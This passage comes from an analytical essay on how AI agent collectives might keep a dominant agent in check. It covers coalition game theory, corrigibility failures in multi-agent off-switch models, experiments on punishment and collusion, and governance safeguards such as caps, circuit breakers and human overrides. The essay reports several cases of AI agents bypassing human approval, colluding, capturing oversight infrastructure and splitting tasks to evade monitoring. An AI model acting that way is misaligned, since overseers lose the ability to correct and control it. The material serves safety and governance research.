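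This doesn't prove that the interference raised the scores, since more active agents might both interfere more and finish more work. But it could have, because stopping an unimportant job frees part of the budget for an important one. The user whose job was stopped still loses it. An operator that looks only at the total might reward the agents that interfere most, and so encourage them to take decisions away from the others.

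## Whether AI agents can keep one another in check

When one agent dominates decisions, the others may notice before their operator does. Some AI safety researchers hope that many agents with different goals would unite against any agent that sought control. They base this hope on a kind of human society in which weaker members routinely unite against anyone who tries to dominate them.

### How hunting bands control their leaders

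People in nomadic hunting bands and many tribes live roughly as political equals, although all three African great apes have marked hierarchies. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that these people deliberately keep would-be rulers down, whereas one common explanation had been circumstance, such as nomads' inability to accumulate much wealth. He calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group still has a hierarchy but the rank and file are on top, combining to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. They stay equal only as long as they keep this up, because assertive individuals never stop appearing.

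In an earlier article, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm reports that such groups can end a person's leadership and, as a last resort, kill. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who made his own deals with outsiders, and !Kung communities in southern Africa may execute extremely aggressive men. A whole community can do this easily if the man has no bodyguards or loyal police.

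Boehm found this pattern mainly in small, self-governing communities, whose members can unite quickly. Ordinary hierarchies returned after the invention of agriculture. P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes him on the "potentially explosive political tension" in any reverse dominance hierarchy. Equality in such a hierarchy often covers men more than women, so a coalition that prevents one man from ruling can still rule over everyone outside it.

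### The AI Leviathan

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies Boehm's idea to AI. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between countries will favour selfish, power-seeking agents. One remedy he proposes is an AI "Leviathan", a group of AI agents that cooperate, with help from people, to stop any agent from exploiting the rest. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state with a monopoly on legitimate force.

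Hendrycks thinks a Leviathan may be the best protection against an AI system that is already malicious, because rules matter little when nobody enforces them. He wants developers to build ways for agents with different goals to cooperate openly, and to do so early. The internet's designers left out security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it.

Boehm's bands and Hobbes's state are very different models, however. In a band, the whole community acts and nobody hands over any power, whereas members of Hendrycks's Leviathan delegate their power to it in exchange for protection and order, much as people do with a police force. Ten agents could perhaps manage without delegation, but ten thousand would probably need a group of enforcers, and a faction could gain power by capturing that group.

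For either version to work, four conditions have to hold:

1. No agent outweighs all the others combined.
2. The others can see when an agent abuses its power.
3. They gain more by resisting than by giving in or waiting.
4. The agents that enforce the peace do not collude to exploit the rest.

Hendrycks states the first condition himself and warns that power is often too concentrated to meet it. He gives the example that eight billionaires own as much wealth as the poorest half of the world's population.

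### One strong agent against six weak ones

Suppose one agent controls 40 of a collective's 100 units of computing resources and six others control 10 each. The first condition holds, because the six have 60 units between them. If a group's strength is the sum of its members' resources, four of the six can match the largest agent and five can outweigh it.

Fewer may be enough if numbers count for more than individual strength. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, modelled how alliances against the strong could have formed among early humans. They took a formula from the theory of warfare, in which a coalition's strength is its members' average strength multiplied by the square of their number. The leader alone then has a strength of 40, and the coalition's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total strength:

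| Weak agents that join | Combined resources | Strength under the square formula | Chance of beating the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 69% |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 86% |
| 6 | 60 | 360 | 90% |

Under this formula, three agents together are stronger than the leader. But an AI leader, unlike a strong man in a hunting band, can copy itself. If it divides its 40 units among four copies, its side has a strength of 10 × 4² = 160, and the coalition needs five members again. Both calculations also assume that resources decide the contest. If the leader holds the only administrator password, even six agents with 60 units may be unable to act against it.

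Each weak agent also has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose the leader will take half of every weak agent's resources unless at least five of them resist, and that resisting costs an agent 3 units whether or not it succeeds. An agent then ends up with:

| How many of the other five resist | Units left if it resists | Units left if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | 2 | 5 |
| Four | 7 | 5 |
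| Five | 7 | 10 |

Resisting benefits an agent only if exactly four others also resist. If fewer do, the agent loses its 3 units for nothing, and if more do, it would have been protected without resisting. Given these numbers, it should resist only if it thinks the chance of exactly four others resisting is above 60%. If each of the others decides independently and resists with probability *p*, that chance is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 41%. Agents that cannot coordinate will therefore all give in, even though each would be better off if they all resisted.

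An agreement that takes effect only when five of the six agents have signed would protect them from resisting in vain, but each would still prefer to be the one who doesn't sign. Requiring all six signatures removes that temptation, because the agreement then fails if anyone refuses. But it also makes the agreement easier to break, since the leader has to buy off only one agent instead of at least two. That agent would accept anything over 2 units, and the leader would then take 30 units from the group.

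### Whether agents would notice and object

In the model of Gavrilets and colleagues, pairs of individuals come into conflict, and bystanders who notice may help one side. Those who win together become more likely to help each other later. Near a threshold, a small increase in the chance that a bystander notices a conflict could take a group from no alliances to at least one whose members always supported each other. If newcomers also inherited the likes and dislikes of a parent or role model, a single alliance of the whole group could form within several generations.

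Agents that pass their memories to their successors might build such an alliance too. But the individuals in the model join fights without considering whether they will win, so they are never tempted to wait for others. Gavrilets and colleagues also found that alliances do not necessarily make a group more equal, because members of a strong alliance can do far better than everyone else.

People often learn about a bad leader from each other. *Banding together to avoid exploitation* reports studies in which people united against domineering leaders, partly because they trusted those leaders less and gossiped about them. AI agents also need a way to share information about a leader through a channel the leader does not control.

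Even agents that can see everything a leader does may not object to being dominated. Boehm traces egalitarian behaviour to people's dislike of being dominated, which small communities turn into a shared policy. An agent told to fix software bugs has no obvious reason to care who is in charge, as long as the bugs get fixed. It would have a reason to resist if the leader took resources it needed for its task, but a clever leader could leave it just enough. Developers could train agents to object to domination, but this might also make them resist legitimate orders.

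### A "democracy of AI"

Soltoggio and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose a collective with no central authority, and argue that agents which share knowledge but keep their own objectives could form a "resilient democracy of AI" as a counterweight to a few large, centralised models. The design may well be resilient, but calling it a democracy overstates what it offers, because the agents have no vote and no procedure for removing a member. Soltoggio and colleagues present the safety claim as a position and do not test it.

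They also acknowledge risks. An agent could send the others knowledge designed to deceive them, and harmful skills could spread before anyone intervened. Shutting down the agents that first spread those skills might then achieve little, because others would already have learned them. Without central governance, it could be unclear who was responsible. They suggest that agents test the knowledge they receive before using it, or share only within a close circle of trusted agents. Testing would help the whole collective, but a trusted circle that kept useful knowledge to itself could become a faction.

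An experiment by Lai and colleagues bears on such hopes because it tested whether selfishness spreads among agents. In their common-pot game, an agent first played against a selfish player that contributed none of its $100. It then played a second agent, which went on to play a third. Lai and colleagues repeated this 20 times with agents that had no history and with agents from their "cocktail party", and measured how much less the first two agents contributed after these encounters:

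| Agents | Fall after meeting the selfish player | Fall after meeting its victim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, no history | $38.50 | $53.00 |
| Claude 2.1, party group A | $20.25 | No effect |
| Claude 2.1, party group B | $13.25 | No effect |
| Claude 3 Opus, no history | $26.00 | $27.35 |
| Claude 3 Opus, from a party | $25.25 | $10.50 |

With Claude 2.1, a shared history seems to have limited the damage, but the sample is tiny. The same agent met the selfish player in both party groups, so the falls of $20.25 and $13.25 both come from one agent. With Claude 3 Opus, a shared history made almost no difference to the agent that met the selfish player, although the next agent in line was still less affected. Both models are now very old.

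The history may also have influenced the agents through its tone rather than through any bond between them. The party agents had read many pages of warm conversation before they played, and the others had read none. A fairer comparison would give the other agents equally warm conversations with strangers. Such controls matter because *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites an audit that found that most reported collective effects among language-model agents vanish or reverse under proper controls.

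Above all, the agents in this game had no way to restrain the selfish player. They could not fine it, exclude it or warn anyone about it. The experiment tested whether agents stay generous when they encounter a selfish player, so a group could pass even if that player kept taking the group's money.

### When agents can punish

Newer experiments do let agents punish each other, with discouraging results. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with four agents, who each received 20 points per round for ten rounds. Each point put into the pot returned 0.4 points to every player. In one version, agents could also spend points to punish one another, and each point spent took three from the target.

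In a well-known experiment with people, the option to punish raised contributions. With language models, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, in one case by more than half of what an agent received per round. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

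Poorly chosen targets could explain some of this. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, and that some models punished the most generous contributors. They did so from the first round, before anyone had punished them, so they were not retaliating. A 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish those who gave little, which suggests that larger models may choose their targets more sensibly. All the models tested were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results may not hold for today's leading models.

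More capable agents might know whom to punish but still prefer to let others do it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose in each round whether to join an institution whose members could reward or punish one another. Punishing cost the enforcer one token and the target three. Everyone benefits if punishment keeps the group cooperating, but only the enforcer pays for it, so agents are tempted to free-ride on enforcement too.

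A low contributor is also an easier target than a dominant agent, which can retaliate. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a game closer to the removal of a ruler. In every round, each agent must vote to remove another, and an agent leaves if it gets enough votes. Agents can message a limited number of others. But all of them win if the group shrinks far enough in time, and the rules give no agent more power than the rest, so the game tests whether agents can agree on a target, whoever it is. To test how agents respond to a Leviathan, researchers could give one agent 40% of the resources and the ability to retaliate, then see whether the others remove it and whether they disband afterwards.

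### Who restrains the enforcers

A coalition strong enough to overthrow a ruler is also strong enough to rule in its place. In the seven-agent example, if five agents defeat the leader and divide its 40 units, each ends up with 15 after subtracting what it lost by resisting, while the agent that stayed out has 10. Dividing the leader's units solves the free-rider problem, because agents that fight end up with more than those that wait. But the five also have a reason to turn the sixth agent away, since six members would end up with less than 14 units each. Any three of the winners would then hold 45 units against 40 for everyone else, so a smaller group could take over next.

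If the coalition gives up the spoils, its members have less reason to exploit anyone, but also less reason to resist the next ruler. Someone outside the collective could reward them for resisting, but would need to know which side was the aggressor.

Enforcers must also be willing to act against members of their own group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* reports some encouraging evidence. Its agents were split into two arbitrarily named groups and handed out points. When a member of an agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, eleven models favoured the outsider and only the four smallest favoured the fellow member. But these groups were little more than labels, and an enforcer that owes its 15 units to its allies has a stronger reason to overlook their misconduct.

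Hendrycks accepts that a Leviathan could turn on people, and writes that cooperation among AI systems would be catastrophic if they colluded against humans. Part of his reply is that a Leviathan replaces the danger of one powerful agent with the danger that the whole system fails, and he thinks it plausible that a group with differing goals would be less risky than a single agent. This is a sensible argument for preferring a Leviathan to a single ruler, but it does not show that a Leviathan is safer than a collective in which operators keep any agent from becoming that powerful.

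Differing goals are also weaker protection than they appear. The competing sellers in Anthropic's simulated market agreed to fix prices because they all gained from it. Enforcers with nothing else in common could likewise agree that enforcers deserve more computing time. Greater differences between their goals can make collusion less likely, but may also slow resistance, because the enforcers may find it harder to agree on when an agent has gone too far.

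Hendrycks also replies that the Leviathan should depend on people. He compares this to corals, which shelter the algae that feed them. Developers might, for example, build AI systems that cannot function properly unless people are doing well. Hendrycks doubts that this would last, because people have little to offer advanced AI systems and competition would favour systems that found a way around the dependence. He recommends it mainly to gain time.

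The same competition could weaken a Leviathan from within. In the version without spoils, an agent that resists ends with 7 units and one that stays out ends with 10, so if an operator expands the agents with the most resources, free riders will gradually replace enforcers. Dependence on people may also do little for a mistreated minority of agents, since an operator that gets good results could leave the ruling coalition alone. People could prevent both outcomes by compensating enforcers and limiting what they may keep, but the agents would no longer be restraining one another on their own.

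## Rules for the collective and human authority over it

AI agents do not reliably restrain one another, so their operators have to set rules for them. Admitting only corrigible agents, meaning those that let people correct them or switch them off, does not guarantee that the group will be corrigible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever all of its agents do. Neither corrigibility nor ethical behaviour has turned out to be reliably compositional.

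### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible, as Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026). They started from a 2017 model of a single agent, which can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent wants what the person wants but doesn't know whether its action would help or harm. Waiting lets the person stop a harmful action. The person makes mistakes, however, and approves an action of value *u* with a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*/*β*)), where a higher *β* means more erratic decisions. If the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it waits when:

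|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*)

The agent therefore defers when it is unsure about its action and trusts the person's judgement. With *σ* and *β* both at 1, it defers if it expects a gain or loss of at most 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Either agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them, so the result is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. The table shows what agent 1 and then agent 2 expects from each combination of choices:

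| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 can improve its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then does better by acting too, and neither can gain by changing its choice again. Waiting has become risky because the manager might approve only the other agent's campaign, which each agent expects would lose money. Both therefore bypass the manager and expect a worse result than if both had waited.

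Corrigibility carries over from individual agents to the group when the effects of their actions simply add up, regardless of the number of agents. But a small departure from additivity is enough to make the group lose it. For example, an agent that expects a gain of 0.4 would defer on its own, but if acting alongside another agent adds a bonus of 0.15, its expected gain rises to 0.55 and it stops deferring.

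In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used two national cyber-defence systems as their example. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system therefore does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one in three, so credible reassurance that the other will wait could solve the problem. Reassurance would not solve the advertising case, where agent 1 does better by acting even if it knows that agent 2 will wait. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already worked out what agents must believe to keep asking for supervision in some simpler games.

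The agents in these models choose at the same time and cannot communicate. They know they disagree, but neither changes its mind. Most importantly, they can act without approval. If the software launches a campaign only after the manager signs off, an agent that wants to bypass the manager cannot do so.

### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

The bank that wanted more profitable loans was one of 12 test cases in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each task to single agents and to teams of agents with assigned roles. Ten were consulting jobs based on conduct that US federal agencies had acted against. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

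Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals than single agents and worse on ethics. Their consulting proposals scored 2.92 points lower for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got a perfect ethics score, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

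The teams' internal checks often failed. In one run of the news project, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without comment. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and sign off.

Opus 4.5, a newer model, closed much of the gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis project, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news project. The GPT models in the study showed no consistent gap. All of these models are now out of date, so the size of the problem today is uncertain. No agent in these teams seized power, but the study is relevant to questions of power because it shows that adding reviewers does not guarantee that anyone will object.

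Dividing a task can also hide harm from outside monitors. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces for separate agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the overall operation. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed rules that apply to the collective, in addition to training each agent.

### Caps on resources and permissions

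In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the possibility that human-level AI will first appear in a network of specialised agents. They propose rules for a market in which such agents would trade services. No agent, orchestrator or group should gather an outsized share of computing power. If monitoring software found one agent monopolising resources or creating new agents unusually fast, it would quarantine the agents involved or impose quotas on them. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest taxing excessive accumulation.

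Such limits block runaway concentration. In the two-agent model with a growth exponent of 1.5, a 60% cap would have stopped the leader during the second round. A tax can work by lowering the exponent. If it reduces the ratio between the agents' resources from *r* to *r*^0.6 in every round, the exponent falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and any lead shrinks over time.

Limits on permissions make it harder for a leader to exclude its rivals. In the DeepMind proposal, each agent registers a role, such as data analyst, and the market's software gives it only the tools and data for that role. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes limiting every agent so that none has enough capability, information and power to dictate to the rest. It includes orchestrators, because an orchestrator with access to everything would recreate the single all-powerful system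 the paper aims to avoid. An operator could restrict an orchestrator to assigning tasks, or have several orchestrators check one another.

The evidence for caps is mostly indirect. Anthropic's server dispute showed what agents can do with administrator rights, but it did not compare them with agents that had fewer rights. Hyland and colleagues argue largely by analogy with firms, markets and living organisms, and accept that their design gets less general capability out of the same computing power. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, cites simulations in which language models quickly used up shared fisheries and pastures in most rounds, although sustainable use was possible. These results are a reason to enforce limits instead of relying on agents' restraint.

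An agent can evade an individual cap by making copies. Five copies that each stay under a 10% limit can hold nearly half of all resources, so a cap has to cover all agents with the same owner or the same goal. Agents may also learn to stay just below a threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping some triggers secret and changing them over time. But an agent that cannot see a rule cannot show that someone applied it unfairly.

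### Separate agents to propose, decide and enforce

A leader that writes the rules, judges who has broken them and imposes the penalties can use all three powers to protect its position. Giving these jobs to different agents, or to software and people, makes that harder. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) compares this arrangement to a courtroom, which works because the judge, attorneys and jury have defined roles, no matter who fills them.

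Designers divide authority among agents, software and people in different ways. In *AgentCity* (2026), agents set budgets and deadlines, software carries out the work, and people settle disputes. People also set the rules for evaluating agents, so no agent can rewrite the standard it must meet to keep its position. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) lets agents propose actions, but a program with fixed rules decides whether to allow them, and changing those rules takes two people. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) writes the division of powers into smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. The contracts also restrict the agents that govern.

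*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence for enforced rules. Pairs of agents ran competing firms and repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm dominating a different product. In the runs with enforcement, one program checked the public market results for signs of collusion, another applied only the penalties listed in a public rulebook, and a permanent log recorded every step. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of the 90 runs with enforcement. Banning collusion in the agents' prompts did not reliably reduce it.

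*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) explains that agents that care only about their own payoff will comply if the penalty exceeds what they could gain by breaking the rules. If the enforcer catches one violation in four, the penalty for a gain of 20 has to exceed 80. Such penalties are a weaker deterrent against a takeover than against price-fixing. No penalty may be large enough to deter an agent that expects to win control of the whole collective, especially if it could then cancel the penalty. The experiment tested collusion between two sellers, not an attempt to take over the enforcement system.

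Separate roles offer little protection if the agents in them make the same mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if the agents erred independently. The agents agreed with one another in 57.2% of the errors, so an alarm triggered only by disagreement would have missed most of them. Anderson recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

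An agent may also mislead an honest judge by controlling what the judge sees. The AAM/5C model's decision program always gives the same verdict on the same facts, so an agent that can falsify the facts can get the verdict it wants. Separating the roles works only if someone else supplies or checks the evidence and the agents in those roles do not collude.

### Authority that expires

When a leader's authority expires after a fixed time, the leader has to persuade someone to renew it, and the others don't have to organise a revolt to end it. Fixed terms therefore address the worry that a leader's advantage becomes harder to reverse as time passes.

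The difference would have mattered in the mixed town of *Emergence World*, where the voting rule could have given each of the three survivors a veto over its own removal. If a leader had needed the same support to renew its term, either of the others could have ended its rule by voting no. But either could also have threatened to block a useful leader's renewal to get something in return.

Little direct evidence supports fixed terms. In the Hugging Face attack, the central coordinators lost their influence without a struggle when their runs ended. But agents can pass on their memories and rules, so a new leader may continue its predecessor's policies. Automatic renewal, or renewal by a copy of the leader, would also make the time limit meaningless.

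An agent can also keep acting on authority that its owner has withdrawn. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an owner authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware and, partway through several days of negotiation, corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. It should have checked again before committing, and a cooling-off period would have given the owner time to cancel. Credentials that expire every hour would limit such errors to an hour, but they require an issuer that is always available. Reid and colleagues note that frequent reissuing works poorly for long-running agents.

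### Identity and reputation

Rules against dominant agents are easy to evade if an agent can return under another name. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent cryptographic identity tied to the person or company that owns the agent. This would help the collective count copies correctly and find hidden coalitions.

Agents that know one another's records can avoid dealing with agents that have cheated or abused their power. To add a financial penalty, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent deposit money before taking on a high-risk task and forfeit the deposit if an independent AI judge finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. A deposit deters an agent only if it exceeds what the agent could gain by misbehaving.

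The main attack on a reputation system is for one agent to pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If an agent registers four identities and has three of them praise the fourth, anyone who counts endorsements will see three satisfied partners. Fake crowds would be easy to hide on Moltbook, where, according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. Having many agents per owner does not prove fraud, but it shows why a reputation system should count the endorsements of one owner's agents together.

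Reputation can also create the concentration it is supposed to prevent, since agents with good scores get more work. *AgentCity* tries to counter this by gradually reducing the weight of old results. Each new result moves an agent's score a fixed fraction of the way towards that result. If the fraction is a tenth, a perfect score of 1 falls to about 0.35 after ten failures in a row, however long the agent's earlier record. The reports may also be too favourable, because language models that summarise them tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues knew of no reputation system in use that solved both this problem and the problem of false identities.

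### Automatic halts

An agent may gain control faster than people can respond. Stock exchanges face a similar problem and use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for AI collectives that would react to sudden jumps in the number of transactions or to one group monopolising resources. The response could range from slowing a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity.

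A pause gives the other agents and the operator time to act while they can still outweigh the leader. But it doesn't reduce the leader's share, so someone still has to do that before activity resumes. The rules for restarting also matter, because an agent that controlled the restart could use a pause to weaken its rivals.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the system paused until someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. *AgentCity* includes freezes that take effect even if the people responsible do not respond to a warning, so the leader does not automatically benefit from their inattention.

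Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has handed to others, so an effective halt needs a record of every task the agent has delegated and every copy it has started. If these run on several companies' platforms, no single operator can stop them all. Reid and colleagues point out that the individual techniques exist but the platforms have no common procedure for using them together. An agent might also set off a false alarm to stop a competitor, so a system that pauses easily is open to abuse.

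### Appeal to a person

Agents could also take a complaint to a person with the power to remove their leader. This would prevent a dominant leader from becoming an autocrat, because the leader would no longer control whether it is removed. It requires a channel that doesn't pass through the leader, credentials that the leader can't revoke, and evidence that the person can understand.

Some agents seem willing to use such a channel. In Anthropic's server dispute, many of the agents that reached a truce asked for a person to step in. But there is no evidence that any agent reported the group behind the Hugging Face attack, so an operator should not rely on complaints alone to detect problems.

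The person may have too many cases to judge them well. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system could overwhelm human reviewers or manipulate them. In the off-switch model, overload can also weaken an agent's reason to defer to the reviewer. If overload makes the reviewer's decisions more erratic, raising *β* from 1 to 2, the range in which an agent defers shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. The advertising agents, which expect a gain of 0.48, would then bypass the manager even if each worked alone.

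The model also assumes that the agent is unsure of its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent certain of its goal has reason to see a human override as a hindrance. Even an uncertain agent may prefer to disable the switch if it can get the same information elsewhere and decide for itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents with no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, so that their willingness to stop would not depend on uncertainty. Such an agent might still resist losing its leadership if it could keep running, because its indifference is only about how long it runs.

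### When agents capture the safeguards

All of these measures depend on infrastructure, such as identity registries, logs and reputation scores. A dominant agent may not need to break the rules if it can control the systems that apply them. Reid and colleagues call this substrate capture: a small group gains influence over the shared environment in which agents work (the substrate), then uses that influence to gain more.

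Suppose agents choose partners by reputation, and reputation comes from other agents' reports. A group whose members praise one another gets more work, which gives it more chances to report on everyone else. If agents with high scores also verify newcomers, the group can decide who gets in. Every newcomer then sees scores and customs that favour the group, and these can persist after the original members leave.

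Agents already build some of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research on the servers through which agents find and use tools. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Agents can write tools without controlling the directories that list them, and Reid and colleagues say that capture by agents has not yet appeared at scale. But a compromised tool can already pass hidden instructions to agents at many organisations that have no contact with each other.

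Rules that agents can amend are vulnerable even if no agent attacks them. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulates an economy in which agents decide how much of their output to share with people and how much to invest in growth, and update their own principles after each round. Agents that share less grow faster, so the principle of sharing tends to die out. It lasted longer when agents' principles also required them to enforce it, but it eventually collapsed. This is an argument for not letting agents amend the most important rules, as in *AgentCity*.

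Several defences can make capture harder. Toolmakers can sign their releases cryptographically so agents can detect tampered copies. Operators can require two people to approve a change to the rules, and can redistribute or reset reputation scores that have become too concentrated. Resets are easiest for things the infrastructure records directly, while market prices and customs among agents are much harder to undo.

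Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of protection that do not tend to fail together. If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all four fail only one time in 10,000. But if they all rely on one identity registry, and there is a 2% chance that an agent will capture it, the chance that they all fail is at least 2%, which is 200 times as high. Adding another safeguard that uses the same registry would hardly help.

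### Who holds the override

The most serious objection to human authority is that it only moves power from a leading agent to whoever can overrule it. The more completely agents obey their overseer, the more that person can do with them. The extreme case is the AI-enabled coup that Forethought describes. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their rules need some central enforcement, which powerful people, as well as agents, could capture.

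The objection is weaker inside one company's system, because the owner can already change the prompts, cut off the computing power and delete the agents. An emergency switch adds little to that power. The objection is much stronger for a market or network that many organisations share, where a single overseer could favour some owners' agents or shut out a competitor's.

One reply is to divide the human authority as well. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies that can each investigate and intervene. Evans and colleagues apply the same principle to governments and companies, writing that "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself". For example, a labour department's AI system could check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's system could examine the government's risk assessments. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026)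 similarly proposes that four kinds of actor in society limit one another's power. These proposals are untested and depend on courts and agencies that can act against powerful owners.

The override can also be narrow. A person who can only pause a collective has less power than one who can give it orders. The power to remove leaders falls in between, since an overseer who threatens to remove every leader that disobeys is giving orders in practice. Requiring a stated reason and a public record for each removal would make such threats easier to detect.

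Different decisions can require different numbers of people. Suppose any one of three overseers can pause a collective, but removing a leader, changing the rules or restarting the collective takes two. If each overseer has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.7%. The chance that at least one is corrupt, and could pause the collective without good reason, is about 14%. That risk may be acceptable because the other two can restart the collective, though they would also need a way to replace a colleague who kept pausing it.

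The calculation assumes that the three overseers do not share an employer or a source of information. If they all rely on summaries from the leading agent, that agent can mislead all three at once. A company can choose overseers for its own agents, and organisations that share a platform can agree on a procedure for choosing them. But on the open internet, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody has the authority to impose common rules on all the agents, so nobody can appoint overseers whom every agent must obey.

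## Designs that limit power and preserve variety of ideas

Agents that choose their own partners can develop distinct views, but they can also form factions. When Lai and colleagues repeated their "cocktail party" with Gemini Pro, some agents began mixing English and Chinese in a single sentence without being told to. A private way of talking may help a pair of agents think differently from the rest or hide a plan. An operator that bans private conversation and breaks up every close group could lose dissent and unusual ideas along with the factions.

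Limiting power and preserving variety conflict when both depend on the same feature of the collective. Private channels let agents develop ideas before others criticize them, but also let agents plot undetected. The two aims are compatible when one agent's dominance makes the others think alike. Weakening a dominant hub, for example, spreads power and leaves more room for other opinions.

Equal influence does not guarantee variety, however. If all agents hear each other all the time, none dominates, but they may all settle on the same idea within minutes. Researchers have studied this problem in human and simulated groups for about twenty years, mostly by changing who can see whose work.

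### Slower communication and longer search

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a simulation of agents solving a complex problem. Each agent copied the best solution among its neighbours if that was better than its own. Otherwise it tried a small change to its own solution and kept the change if it helped. An agent searching this way can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, even though better ones exist. When information spread quickly, the whole group soon settled on one solution, often not the best. Groups with slower communication did worse at first, but they explored for longer and ended with better solutions.

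This result depends on agents always copying the best solution they can see. *Better than Best* reports simulations in which each agent instead picks at random among the solutions that are better than its own. Groups that follow this rule can outperform groups that always copy the best. The rule should also limit a leading agent's influence, because the agents that see its solution won't all copy it.

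The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar benefit in 2010 in a model of scientists choosing between two methods, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 49.9% of the time. In each round, a scientist applies the method that currently looks better 1,000 times and sees the neighbours' results as well. Two numbers, *α* and *β*, represent a scientist's opinion of a method, and the expected success rate is *α*/(*α* + *β*). After *s* successes in *n* attempts, it becomes:

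(*α* + *s*)/(*α* + *β* + *n*)

If method A works 80% of the time and method B works 75% of the time, a scientist who is right about B but expects A to work only 25% of the time will keep using B. The scientist then gets no new results from A that could reveal the mistake. A whole group can make the same mistake if everyone hears at once about a run of bad luck with A.

Zollman compared three networks of scientists choosing between two methods: a ring, in which each scientist has two neighbours; a wheel, which adds a central member connected to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone sees all results. Scientists in the ring settled on the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. A designer who only equalised influence could therefore choose the complete network, which has no hub but performed worst. The ring also spreads influence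 evenly, but it keeps both methods in use for longer.

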